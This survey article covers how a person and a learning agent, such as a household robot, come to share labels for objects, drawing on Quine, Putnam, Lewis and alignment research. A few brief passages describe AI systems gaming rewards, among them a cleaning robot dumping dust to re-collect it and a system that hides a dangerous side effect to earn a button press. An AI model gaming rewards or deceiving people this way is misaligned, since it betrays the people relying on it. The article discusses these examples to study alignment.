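# Shared Human–Agent Semantic Maps: Checking That Labels for Things in an Environment Mean the Same to a Person and a Learning Agent

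## What it means for a person and an agent to share labels

A person and a learning agent, such as a household robot, share labels when the words they exchange refer to the same things in their surroundings for both of them. People rely on shared labels whenever they instruct or correct a machine in ordinary language. A mismatch can go unnoticed because both can use a word confidently while applying it to different objects. Philosophers of language, roboticists, machine-learning researchers and psychologists who study teams have worked on parts of this problem, mostly under different names.

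Suppose a robot and its owner share a kitchen with 20 objects in it. The owner calls six of them mugs, including two without handles. The robot applies "mug" to five objects, all with handles: four of the owner's mugs and a measuring jug. When the owner asks for the mugs to go on the top shelf, the robot shelves its five objects, leaving two mugs on the counter and putting the jug out of reach. If the owner then says "no, that's wrong", the robot can't tell from those words whether the problem is the shelf, the stacking or what it counts as a mug.

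### Terms and notation

A label is a word or phrase that picks out something in the environment, such as "mug" or "left of the stove". Its referent is the particular thing it picks out on one occasion. If the owner says "pass me the mug" and there is one mug on the table, that mug is the referent. A label's extension, for a given person or agent, is the set of all things they would apply it to. For example, the extension of "mug" contains six objects for the owner but five for the robot. Each extension depends on a representation, meaning the internal variables a person or an agent uses to encode the environment. The robot may rely mostly on a variable for handles to decide what counts as a mug, while the owner may go by what people drink coffee from.

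A semantic map here is the set of links one party makes between labels and the things they refer to. Roboticists usually use the term for a spatial map with names for places and objects, which lets a robot drive to "the sink". A robot can do well in one sense and badly in the other. For example, it could locate all 20 objects to the millimetre and still label the measuring jug "mug".

Let X be the set of 20 objects. For any label w, let h_w be the function that equals 1 for each object in X that the person would call w and 0 for every other object, and let a_w be the corresponding function for the agent. In the kitchen, h_mug and a_mug are equal for 17 objects. Both are 1 for the four mugs with handles and 0 for 13 other objects. They differ for the two mugs without handles and the jug.

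Agreement can then be defined as one of several relations between the two functions. The strictest requires h_w(x) = a_w(x) for every x in X, which "mug" does not satisfy. A looser one requires equal answers only for the objects in a given task, so "mug" satisfies it if the task involves only the four mugs with handles. One can also score the overlap between the extensions, though how good the agreement looks for the same kitchen depends on the score used.

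The functions are an idealisation, because people hesitate over borderline cases and "left of" needs a function of two objects and a viewpoint. No one can inspect h_mug directly. An observer has only the owner's answers about objects that have come up so far, and Quine and Putnam both doubted that such evidence could determine what a word refers to.

### Six kinds of mismatch

Two semantic maps can differ in six ways, and a single label can suffer from more than one of them.

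| Kind | How the maps differ | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | One party has no link for the label | The owner asks for the trivet, a word the robot has never connected to anything |
| Merged | One party has a single category where the other has two | The robot treats the ladle and the serving spoon as the same kind of thing and brings either for either word |
| Split | One party divides a category that the other treats as one | The owner sees two tea towels; the robot files the folded one and the hanging one as different kinds of object |
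| Swapped | Two labels have changed places | The salt and sugar jars look alike, and the robot has them the wrong way round |
| Wrong scope | The extension is too wide, too narrow or both | The robot's "mug" leaves out two mugs and takes in the jug |
| Wrong instance | The extension is right but the referent is wrong | The owner asks for "my mug" and the robot, which can tell mugs from everything else, brings a guest's |

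Some of these cases are visible in the notation. With swapped jars, a_salt equals h_sugar and a_sugar equals h_salt. The robot can fetch the guest's mug even if h_mug and a_mug agree perfectly, because those functions specify which things are mugs, not whose mug the owner wants. The tea towel mismatch is harder to detect, because the robot may answer "yes" to "is this a tea towel?" for both towels while using a separate internal category for each. The owner finds out only after teaching the robot to wash one towel at 60 degrees and seeing that it doesn't apply the lesson to the other.

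Each kind also needs a different remedy. A robot with no link for "trivet" needs to be shown a trivet. If the robot applies "mug" too widely, it needs an example of something that is not a mug, because it could keep accepting the jug however many more mugs it saw.

### Grounding a label, and grounding it alike

Grounding a label means connecting it to what it stands for in perception and action. In the classic statement of the difficulty, *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked how symbols that a program manipulates by explicit rules, based only on their shapes, could have meanings of their own instead of borrowing them from the people who interpret them. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more characters. Harnad thought this was difficult but possible for a person who already has a first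 language, since codebreakers manage something similar by drawing on a language and a world they know. He thought it was impossible for someone with no first language, and a purely symbolic model of the mind is in the same position.

Harnad proposed a solution that starts with the senses. A system first forms "iconic" representations, which are analogue copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sensory surfaces. These let it discriminate, meaning tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are. They don't let it identify something as a horse, because icons of horses blend into icons of mules and donkeys. Identification requires a "categorical" representation, which keeps only the features that reliably separate members of the category from things the system might confuse with them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn those features from examples paired with names.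 Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded this way, "zebra" can be learned from a description that combines them, and a person who has never seen a zebra could use that description to recognise one. He proposed judging success by a formal test of whether the system handles symbols systematically and a behavioural test of whether it can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to.

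The kitchen robot's "mug" is grounded by this account, because the robot has cameras and has learned a feature that reliably separates five objects from the other fifteen. But its grounding differs from the owner's. Harnad's mechanism suggests how this happens. The network learns whatever features resolve the confusions it has met so far, and Harnad described the result as provisional. If a robot trained on mugs with handles and on bowls and glasses without them, handles alone would be enough to identify every mug it had seen. Labels built from "mug", such as "clean mug" and "mug for guests", then inherit the error along with the grounding.

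The narrower question, then, is whether two parties ground a label alike. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, help to keep the questions apart. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding:

- referential grounding, which ties a representation to things in the world;
- sensorimotor grounding, which ties it to perceptual and motor representations inside the same system;
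- relational grounding, which ties words to other words;
- communicative grounding, in which speakers calibrate what they mean with each other;
- epistemic grounding, which ties words to a store of knowledge.

They mainly argue that some language models, particularly after further training on human feedback, can have referential grounding without cameras or a body. Others find this hard to accept. The argument responds to Bender and Koller, who imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways and learns to imitate their messages without ever encountering the things they mention, such as coconuts.

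Whether a person and a machine share labels does not depend on how that dispute is resolved. A machine whose symbols had only borrowed meaning might still sort the kitchen exactly as the owner does, while one with meanings entirely its own might sort it differently. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that because speakers differ in perception, knowledge and concepts, they can ground the same expression referentially in different ways and so have to negotiate a common usage. They also allow that the castaways in their version of the octopus story might never notice the substitution. In that case, the castaways could not learn from a fluent exchange of words what, if anything, the other end of the cable connects to "coconut".

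### Common ground and shared mental models

Even if the robot's "mug" came to cover exactly the owner's six objects, that match would not be common ground if neither of them knew about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of Betty, who can tell Fred and Barney about her visit in two separate emails or in one message addressed to both. Either way both men know she is coming, but only the joint message makes it common ground between them. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, includes everything that the members of a group take themselves to share, whether they know it, believe it, perceive it or merely assume it. Some theorists define common ground as an endless series in which each person knows something, each knows that each knows it, and so on. Clark objects that four steps of the series already give two people 30 propositions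 to track, and ten people more than 11,000. He takes a more plausible account from the philosopher David Lewis, in which people rely on a shared basis, such as an agreement they made aloud. Adding to common ground is also called "grounding", but the term "conversational grounding" avoids confusion with Harnad's problem. According to Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, people in conversation try to reach the mutual belief that they have understood each other well enough for their current purposes. An owner who knows that the robot overlooks mugs without handles can meet that standard tonight by adding "and the two small ones by the kettle", even though the robot's "mug" still doesn't match the owner's.

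Researchers who study teams use a broader notion than shared labels. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2023) defines a mental model as a knowledge structure that people use to describe, explain and predict the world. A team has a shared mental model when its members have similar models of their task and of the team itself. *A Framework for developing and using shared mental models in human-agent teams* (Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams, 2017) also includes the equipment and the members' roles. Labels are therefore only one component. The owner and the robot could agree on the name of everything in the kitchen and still leave the dishes unwashed because each expected the other to do them. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) notes that shared mental models in general don't require teammates to have identical knowledge. It adds that efforts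 to explain AI systems to their users often run in one direction, with the person learning about the system while the system keeps no model of the person. Most of the evidence that shared mental models improve performance comes from human teams, and Andrews and colleagues caution that it is unclear how the idea changes when some members are artificial.

### Learning from rewards and from feedback

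The harm a mismatch does depends on how the agent learns. Many agents learn through a reward function, a rule that scores situations or behaviour to represent what the person wants. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a function that assigns a number to every state of the world. The person knows the desired task and so knows this function implicitly, but the robot has to learn it from the person. The robot ultimately needs a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

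Bobu and colleagues describe two ways a robot can learn from a person. In imitation learning, the robot copies the person's actions. This requires no theory of the person, but the robot also copies the person's mistakes and performs poorly when conditions change. In reward learning, the robot treats demonstrations, corrections or comparisons as evidence about the reward function, then works out a policy that scores well on it. The reward function is meant to capture why a behaviour is good, so what the robot learns can carry over better to new situations, but this method requires more data and assumptions about how people behave.

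The robot often computes the reward from features, which are measurable properties of a situation. For carrying a coffee mug, these might be the efficiency of the movement, the tilt of the mug and its distance from the user's belongings. If the features leave out something the person cares about, a reward learned from them cannot account for it. A standard example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for collecting dust and learns to dump dust on the floor so that it can sweep it up again.

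Inverse reinforcement learning is the version of reward learning in which an observer watches someone act and infers the reward function behind the behaviour. An agent that sees a person avoid spinach at home, to take an example from Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, can predict what the person will avoid in a restaurant. The inference follows Bayes' rule. Write R for a candidate reward function and ζ for the observed sequence of states and actions. Then

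P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) · P(R) / P(ζ).

P(R) is how plausible the candidate reward R seemed beforehand. The observer computes P(ζ | R) by estimating how likely a competent planner with reward R would have been to take each observed action, then multiplying these probabilities. P(ζ) only scales the result so that the candidates' probabilities sum to one.

The standard method's weak point is that it assumes the imagined planner understands the situation as the observer does. Rane and colleagues describe a pedestrian who stands in a bike lane without realising what it is. An observer who assumes that the pedestrian knows may conclude that the pedestrian wants to get hit by a bicycle. A robot can make a similar mistake at the sink when it watches its owner wash six vessels and leave the jug. If the owner wanted clean mugs, then by the robot's understanding of "mug" the owner should have washed the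 jug and skipped two of the six. The correct explanation therefore looks improbable to the robot, and it moves towards a wrong one.

Language models mostly learn people's preferences differently, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank samples of the model's behaviour, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward in further training. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concept Alignment* that this method operates on behaviour, and that nobody knows exactly how the resulting changes affect the model's concepts.

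Bobu and colleagues stress that in all these methods, the person gives input based on one representation and the robot interprets it through another. The robot can therefore credit feedback to something other than what the person was reacting to. For example, praise for shelving a blue mug may strengthen the robot's preference for blue things, or for that shelf.

### Concepts before values

Value alignment means building AI systems that act in accordance with human values. Rane and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment* that agreement on concepts has to come first. A young child who sees juice poured from a short glass into a tall one thinks there is now more of it. The child and an adult may both want fair shares and still disagree about who got more, because the child does not yet have the adult's concept of volume. Their machine example is an image classifier that had learned to apply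 "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. Such a system could try to follow an instruction about wolves but respond to snow instead.

The argument is convincing for values that concern particular things. If the owner insists that mugs never go in the dishwasher, the robot can accept the rule and still ruin the two mugs without handles because it doesn't count them as mugs. Rane and colleagues' 2023 paper adds support from simulated mazes and an experiment with 100 people. But "prerequisite" can suggest that a person and an agent must agree on more than the argument requires. The 2024 paper notes that one person may think of a red, sweet apple and another of a green, tart one, and that the two can talk about apples perfectly well. To follow the dishwasher rule, the owner and the robot must agree on what counts as a mug and a dishwasher, but they can differ over what counts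 as a ladle.

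## Deciding what counts as agreement

A person and a robot can agree on what counts as a mug in several senses. Anyone testing the robot has to choose among them first, because the same robot can meet one standard and fail another.

### Four standards

The least demanding standard requires that the person and the agent use a label for the same thing on a given occasion. If someone asks for the mug and the robot passes the only mug on the table, they meet this standard, whatever else the robot would call a mug.

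The next standard is the same extension in familiar scenes, meaning that both parties apply the label to the same things. In the kitchen notation, h_w(x) = a_w(x) for every x in a set of things both parties have already dealt with. A stricter standard requires the same equality for things neither has encountered, such as an enamel camping cup that the owner buys next month. The strictest standard requires the same underlying concept, so that both parties apply the label on the same grounds and draw the same conclusions from it. An owner who thinks of mugs as vessels for hot drinks expects a mug to survive boiling water, while a robot that matches shapes makes no such prediction.

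| Standard | Purposes it suits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same referent on this occasion | A single request whose result the person sees at once | The next request, with other objects on the table |
| Same extension in familiar scenes | Repeated chores in a kitchen whose contents rarely change | A new purchase |
| Same extension in new scenes | Standing rules, shopping, work in other people's homes | Objects unlike any in the test |
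| Same underlying concept | Teaching new labels by definition, reasoning about cases nobody can list beforehand | Errors of perception |

Meeting one standard doesn't guarantee meeting another. A robot with exactly the owner's concept might bring a bowl in bad light, while one with a crude handle detector might bring the right mug every morning for years. Clark and Brennan's criterion for conversation, understanding well enough for current purposes, suggests choosing the weakest standard that the purpose allows. That choice depends largely on whether the person can undo a mistake. An owner who is passed the wrong mug can hand it back, but agreement on four familiar mugs is not enough if the robot has been told to throw out the chipped ones while the owner is away.

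Quine and Putnam give reasons to think that no amount of evidence from speech could show that two parties have the same concept, or even that their words have the same extensions. This is a reason not to require the same concept in every case, even as a precaution.

### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist tentatively writes down "Rabbit". The linguist can't confirm this guess just by waiting for more remarks. If the language has separate sentences for "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit", the speaker volunteers only one at a time, so the linguist can't see that the speaker would also accept "Animal" whenever a rabbit appears. The linguist therefore has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note each answer. At first the linguist also has to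 guess which words mean yes and no, and can check by repeating the speaker's own remarks and noting which word the speaker replies with.

Quine defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence as the class of all stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it, paired with the class of all those that would prompt dissent. A stimulation is a pattern of light or other input at the senses, not the object that produces it, since a good fake rabbit would prompt the same answer as a real one.

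Quine argued that even if the linguist establishes that "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have exactly the same stimulus meaning, the word "gavagai" might not refer to rabbits. It could refer to brief temporal stages of rabbits, to undetached rabbit parts, to the single scattered object that all rabbits make up, or to the universal rabbithood. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts, so the speaker would give the same answers whichever of these the word referred to.

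Pointing doesn't help, because a finger aimed at a rabbit is also aimed at a part of one. Pointing to an ear and then a foot and asking "is this the same gavagai as that?" doesn't settle the matter either, because the linguist has to translate "same". If the expression used means "belongs to the same animal as", a yes fits rabbit parts as well as whole rabbits. For each candidate referent, the linguist can adjust the translations of "same", plurals and articles until everything the speaker says fits.

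The owner can discover the mismatch over the kitchen measuring jug by holding up the jug and asking. But suppose the robot's "mug" referred to undetached mug parts, and its "two" and "same" had compensating meanings. The robot would still put two whole mugs on the table when the owner asked for two, and no chore could expose the difference or go wrong because of it.

Quine also showed that a person can respond differently to two terms that apply to the same things. "Indian nickel" and "buffalo nickel" both name an American coin with an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other. A novice may believe that all Indian nickels are buffalo nickels, yet some sights will prompt the novice to accept only the first name. A tester who shows a robot only one side of each object could therefore record a mismatch between labels that cover the same things.

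### Putnam's permutation argument

Putnam used mathematical logic to reach a similar conclusion in *Realism and Reason* and later writings. He argued that settling which sentences are true does not settle what their words refer to. The permutation version of the argument reassigns the referents and adjusts the predicates to match, so the same sentences stay true.

A table has a clean mug, a dirty bowl and a dirty spoon on it, and the spoon is in the mug. The function π sends the mug to the bowl, the bowl to the spoon and the spoon to the mug. We can reinterpret every expression by applying π to whatever it ordinarily picks out.

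| Expression | Ordinary reading | Shifted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "the mug" | the mug | the bowl |
| "the bowl" | the bowl | the spoon |
| "the spoon" | the spoon | the mug |
| "is clean" | true of the mug only | true of the bowl only |
| "is in" | relates the spoon to the mug | relates the mug to the bowl |

"The mug is clean" is true on the ordinary reading. It is also true on the shifted reading, where "the mug" refers to the bowl and "is clean" applies to the bowl. "The bowl is clean" is false on both readings, since on the shifted one "the bowl" refers to the spoon and "is clean" does not apply to the spoon. "The spoon is in the mug" is true on both readings.

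The same holds for every other sentence. If P is the set of things a predicate applies to, an object x belongs to P exactly when π(x) belongs to π(P), so each simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences built from these with "not", "and" or "or" keep theirs too, because their truth depends only on the truth of their parts. Sentences with "everything" or "something" do too, because π reaches each object exactly once. Three objects allow five such shifts besides the ordinary reading, and the 20 objects in the kitchen allow about 2.4 billion billion.

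The scheme still works after the bowl is washed, provided that the shifted "is clean" is true of the spoon whenever the bowl is clean, and likewise for each other object in the circle. Putnam's own example also adjusts to the situation. His reinterpreted "cat" refers to cherries in situations where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, and to other things in other situations, so "a cat is on a mat" is true in exactly the same possible situations as before.

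*The Price of Inscrutability* divides arguments of this kind into two premises. The first is that whatever settles the meaning of a language constrains only whole sentences. The second is that many different assignments of referents give every whole sentence the right value. The second premise is technical and open to proof, and the three objects on the table illustrate it. The first is controversial, and it looks weak for a robot with a gripper because the owner can see which object the gripper closes on.

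### Causal links and natural categories

One of the main replies is that causal links tie words to things. Light from the mug reaches the robot's camera and leads it to say "the mug". Light from the bowl doesn't lead it to say this, so the shifted reading is wrong. Putnam answered that a theory of causal links is just more theory, meaning more sentences, and a permutation keeps those true too by shifting what "cause" and "light" refer to. Lewis (1984) replied in *Putnam's Paradox* that this misunderstands the constraint, because a correct interpretation has to conform to the causal links themselves, not just make the sentences about them true.

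Lewis's reply is convincing for machines. An engineer who traces a signal from the camera to the gripper is examining the causal link itself, whatever the robot would say about causation. Choosing the right link is harder. *Putnam's paradox* (2025), a metaphysics course handout, reports that Putnam asked what guarantees that a causal chain is the right one. The robot's use of "mug" is caused by mugs, but also by handles, training photographs and the people who labelled the photographs. Causal links rule out the bowl as the meaning of "mug", but they don't settle whether the word means mugs or small things with handles.

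Lewis preferred another constraint, which he adapted from the philosopher G. H. Merrill. Most classes of things are arbitrary collections, but a few have boundaries that follow objective similarities and differences. Lewis held that these natural classes are more eligible to be what a word refers to. Eligibility comes in degrees: the class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, which is more eligible than the class of green things. The class of "grue" things (green if someone examines them before a certain date, and otherwise blue) is less eligible still. On his view, the right interpretation best balances choosing eligible referents with making what people say come true. The shifted "is clean" does badly on eligibility because only the permutation unites the things it applies to.

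Lewis's view requires a strong assumption about the world. In *Putnam's Paradox*, van Fraassen (1997) calls the view "anti-nominalism" because it holds that classes are real and divide into natural and arbitrary ones. Philosophers also disagree about how Lewis meant it to work. In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson describes the usual reading, on which a predicate means the most natural property roughly consistent with its use, and reports a challenge to it. Williams (2005) argues that eligibility follows from independently motivated ideas and is not an ad hoc repair, but that it has severe limitations.

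According to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, a property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties. The robot's reading of "mug" as "small open vessel with a handle" probably has a shorter definition in those terms than the owner's reading, "vessel that people in this house drink coffee from", so the robot's reading could be the more eligible one. Naturalness is a good reason to dismiss "mug until Tuesday, then spoon", but the owner shouldn't use it to decide whether the jug is a mug.

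### Tracking a referent across environments

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, treats this as an empirical question. He counts a symbol in an agent as grounded, or referring to a thing, when it tracks that thing reliably enough, across a wide range of environments, for an observer to use the symbol as evidence about it. One measure is the conditional entropy H(V | G), where G is a variable inside the agent and V is a variable in the world. It is the average uncertainty about V that remains once the observer knows G, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

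In the kitchen, V could be whether the owner would call an object a mug, and G whether the robot would. For an object drawn at random from the 20, an observer has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the owner's answer. Learning the robot's answer reduces this to 0.61 bits, or to zero if the two mugs without handles and the jug are out of the room. The same symbol can therefore be perfectly grounded in one set of environments and poorly grounded in another.

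Armstrong illustrates this with temperature. In a laboratory, a thermostat's internal reading and a person's thermometer-based estimate both match the room's temperature. Outside the laboratory, if someone leaves the sensor in the sun, the thermostat reads too high, whereas a person would move the thermometer into the shade. A clever enough saboteur could mislead the person too, but the person is better able to adapt, which shows some understanding of how temperature relates to sunlight, fridges and faulty wires.

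A competent meteorologist who guesses carelessly while off duty is a problem for the definition, because the guess tracks the temperature poorly. Armstrong therefore extends the definition to cover the agent's model of the symbol, so the concept is still well grounded if the meteorologist knows how sunlight affects a thermometer. The same extension would cover a robot that knows the mugs well but glances at the table too quickly.

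Coextensive labels, which apply to exactly the same things, are a hard test for any criterion based on tracking. Armstrong considers a neural network that has learned to sort pictures of black cats from pictures of white dogs. Its output tracks "cat" and "black" equally well, and he holds that within this set of pictures there is no answer to which of the two it represents. A network can also answer correctly throughout training despite having learned the wrong meanings, an error known as a reasoning shortcut. The labels can be separated with a contrast scene, which is built so that two readings call for different answers, such as a picture of a black dog.

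Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts always appear together, so Armstrong accepts that "gavagai" stands for both. He adds that the speaker's brain might contain separate variables for "part" and "undetached", and an observer could check whether they become active along with the word. It is reasonable to treat this case differently from the confusion of "cat" with "black", which will cause an error when a black dog appears, because confusing rabbits with their undetached parts will never cause one.

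Environments that nobody has sampled are a more serious problem. Even a wide range can leave out the scene that matters, and perfect tracking inside the range doesn't logically guarantee anything outside it. Successful adaptation to sunlight and faulty wires gives some reason to expect success elsewhere, but only inductively. Armstrong's criterion at least requires an observer to name the range. It also allows for cases where a concept doesn't clearly apply, so the robot makes no mistake about a chocolate mug if its owner can't decide whether it is a mug.

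Conditional entropy also doesn't depend on which name goes with which thing. With the swapped salt and sugar jars, the robot's answer to "is this the salt?" leaves no uncertainty about the truth, because an observer who knows about the swap can reverse every answer, but the robot still ruins the soup. Conditional entropy can show whether something inside the agent carries the right information, but checking a word requires comparing h_w and a_w directly.

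### Variables in the person's own model

All of this assumes that V exists in the world and can be tracked. John Wentworth questions that assumption in *The Pointers Problem*. The post represents a person as an agent who has a model of the world and chooses actions to maximise expected utility, where utility is a numerical measure of how good things are for that person. Most variables in the model are latent, meaning that the person infers them and never observes them directly. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are latent variables, while the light reaching the person's eyes is not. Utility depends mostly on the latent variables. For example, people want others to be happy, not just to look happy, and this includes others they will never meet.

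When an AI system tries to serve a person, its model has different variables from the person's. The pointers problem is to say which functions of variables in the environment, or in the system's model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and what "correspond" means. Sometimes nothing corresponds, as when a person cares about the happiness of ghosts. The system may predict poorly if it adopts the person's model, but the things the person cares about may be undefined in its own.

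Asking the person to judge outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. In one of the post's examples, a system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world contains a mass killing in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as the others. When the pictures do show mass graves, the person ranks the world low, and the system may conclude that the person wants killings to stay out of the news.

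In a kitchen version of the problem, the owner tells the robot to take special care of "grandmother's mug", not knowing that a guest broke it years ago and bought an identical one. The robot can locate the mug the owner points to, but the mug the owner cares about no longer exists. A comment under *The Pointers Problem* argues that the right response in such cases depends on the person's preferences, so designers shouldn't impose a general rule for matching one model to another. The owner might want the replacement treated with the same care or might stop caring about it, and the robot can only find out by asking the owner.

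One reply to the pointers problem is that a capable language model can find the right variable from an English description. If someone says "pass the butter", the model takes this to mean the butter on the table, not a packet in a shop. The reply has considerable force for everyday words, because the vast amount of human writing used to train the model contains plenty of evidence about how people use them. But "understands what I mean" can refer either to identifying the things in the world that the speaker has in mind or to predicting how the speaker will react to words. A system that is excellent at predicting reactions could use that ability to produce whatever makes the speaker say "yes, exactly".

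A system may understand a concept and still not act on it. Suppose training rewards a system whenever a person presses a button, and the person offers to press it in return for a fusion generator design. The system may know precisely what the person wants and still provide a design with a dangerous side effect that the person won't notice until after pressing the button. Making an agent act on a concept is therefore a separate task from finding the concept in its model. Some people include both tasks in the pointers problem and others include only the second, but this disagreement is mainly about terminology. A correct variable inside the system is of little use to a person who can't tell which one it is. The research problem of getting a system to report what it knows is called eliciting latent knowledge.

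### When translation between two models is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask in *Natural Latents* when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains enough information to reconstruct a given latent variable. Their two agents make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. They call a latent variable Λ "natural" if it meets two conditions.

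- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Once an agent knows Λ, seeing one part gives it no further information about the other.
- Redundancy: each part alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if the owner's latent variable is natural and the robot's meets at least the mediation condition, the owner's variable is a function of the robot's. Any information that X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through the robot's variable, and the owner's variable consists entirely of such information because it can be read from either part alone.

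They also prove that, among variables that mediate, only natural ones have this guarantee. The robot might use X₁ or X₂ as its latent variable, since each trivially meets the mediation condition. The guarantee covers both cases only if the owner's variable can be computed from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Suppose a supplier fills each crate with only mugs or only glasses and paints each item red or blue according to its own coin toss. X₁ and X₂ are what someone sees on taking out two items. The kind of vessel is a natural latent because either item reveals it and, once it is known, seeing one item doesn't help predict the colour of the other. If the owner tracks the kind and a robot tracks the kind plus the first item's colour, the owner's variable can still be computed from the robot's by ignoring the colour. But a robot that tracked only the kind could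 not supply the owner's variable if the owner also cared about the first item's colour.

Real variables rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell extend the results to approximate cases. In one example, a coin has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The same side nearly always comes up more often in both batches. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about this, twice as much.

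The assumptions are hard for a person and a robot to meet. Both must make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and agree on how to divide the world into those parts. The owner and the robot make different predictions about a scene if only one of them expects people to drink from vessels without handles. Each agent's latent variables must also account, at least approximately, for everything that connects the two parts, and an engineer may not know which variables in a neural network do this. Natural latents also don't always exist. The temperature of a gas is a good candidate because it can be measured from any sizeable portion of the gas. The boundary between a mug and a cup depends partly on local habit, and it may not be recoverable from any two parts of a scene.

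The theorem also covers only variables, not the words attached to them. The swapped jars satisfy its guarantee because the owner's variable can be computed perfectly from the robot's. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. They point out that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies have picked out most of the candidate referents before hearing it. This is a good reason to expect the owner and robot to agree on "dog" or "water" after little teaching, but the owner still has to check.

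### Agreement for stated scenes and decisions

A usable standard can therefore do without identical concepts, and it has to compare more than words. Let S be a set of scenes and D a set of decisions that depend on the label w. For a decision d in a scene s, write d(s, h_w) for the action it calls for if the person settles what counts as w, and d(s, a_w) for the action if the agent settles it. The person and the agent agree on w for S and D when

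d(s, h_w) = d(s, a_w) for every s in S and every d in D.

The comparison is between actions on actual objects, such as which vessel the gripper closes on. A reading of "mug" as "undetached mug part" passes if it never changes what the robot does, and ignoring it does no harm. The swapped jars fail if D includes cooking. For requests that identify one particular thing, such as "my mug", the comparison uses the two parties' referents in place of h_w and a_w.

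Some errors with a single label are worse than others. If S contains all 20 objects and D contains the dishwasher rule, the owner and the robot disagree about three objects. Two of those errors could each ruin a mug, while the third makes the robot needlessly wash a jug by hand. Reporting 17 correct out of 20 would conceal that difference. Where some errors are tolerable, the owner can replace strict equality with a limit on the expected harm from errors. This also requires an estimate of how often each scene occurs.

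For a few familiar objects, the owner can check every case. A set such as "any drinking vessel sold in this town" is too large for that, so the owner has to test a sample and use the result to estimate agreement in similar scenes. The enamel camping cup belongs to S only if the owner's description of S covers it. If it doesn't, the robot should ask before putting the cup in the dishwasher.

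## Teaching the labels, and why task success does not prove they were learned

A robot that asked about every unfamiliar object would soon exhaust its owner, so it has to learn most labels in other ways. The owner can show it round the house and name things. The robot can also take labels from a model trained on captioned pictures, learn from examples that someone marks as right or wrong, or practise a task and keep the meanings that earn the most reward. These methods require very different amounts of human effort, and none fully determines what a label means.

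| Method | Main cost | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Guided tour | The owner's time and attention | How far each name extends, and everything the owner didn't mention |
| Pretrained vision-language model | Almost nothing for the owner | Whether the owner uses the word as the training captions did |
| Direct supervision | A human judgement for each example | Combinations of things that nobody marked |
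| Reward alone | Millions of steps of practice | The choice between meanings that earn the same reward |

### Guided tours

In the mid-2000s, roboticists had people lead a robot through a building and name things along the way while the robot built a geometric map with a laser scanner. *Bringing Together Human and Robotic Environment Representations* describes a pilot by Topp, Huettenrauch and colleagues with five people, on the office floor where they had all worked for about two years. The researchers asked them to point out everything the robot would need to know to fetch things later, and deliberately gave no examples. An experimenter typed in the labels so that speech recognition couldn't cause errors. Each person spent 11 to 25 minutes with the robot.

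All five people took the robot to the kitchen, but some named the room and others named only things inside it. One person named no rooms at all, reasoning that the robot needed to know where it could do something, such as at the coffee machine or the fridge. Nobody named the corridor, although everyone pointed out places along it. Five people are too few to show how common each habit is, but the pilot shows that a robot can finish a tour with no label for a room it has just visited.

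A name can also be ambiguous about how much it covers. Kruijff, Zender and colleagues, in *Situated dialogue and understanding spatial organization*, note that people on such tours used "This is the kitchen" for a whole room and also for the cooking area within one. Their own robot used general knowledge to infer that an unnamed room was a kitchen if it saw a coffee machine there, which would be wrong for an office with a coffee machine. Its speech recogniser was right more than 90% of the time, so Kruijff and colleagues concluded that the remaining misunderstandings were mainly about meaning.

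That robot acknowledged a new label with "okay", so the person could not tell whether it had stored the room or the cooking area. The robot in Topp and colleagues' pilot gave a better clue by turning a full circle to look around before storing a room and staying still when storing a single place. An experimenter chose which behaviour to use, but three of the four people who had shown the robot both rooms and places noticed the difference and thought it appropriate.

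Later systems added pointing. *Living with Robots* (Gemignani, Capobianco and colleagues, 2015) describes a prototype in which the user shines a laser pointer at an object and names it. The robot then cuts the object out of its camera image around the dot. Quine's question about what a pointing finger picks out becomes a practical problem here, because the robot can include parts of other things. On average, 27% of the pixels it selected for recycling bins belonged to something else, sometimes a neighbouring cabinet or wall, compared with 3% for cabinets.

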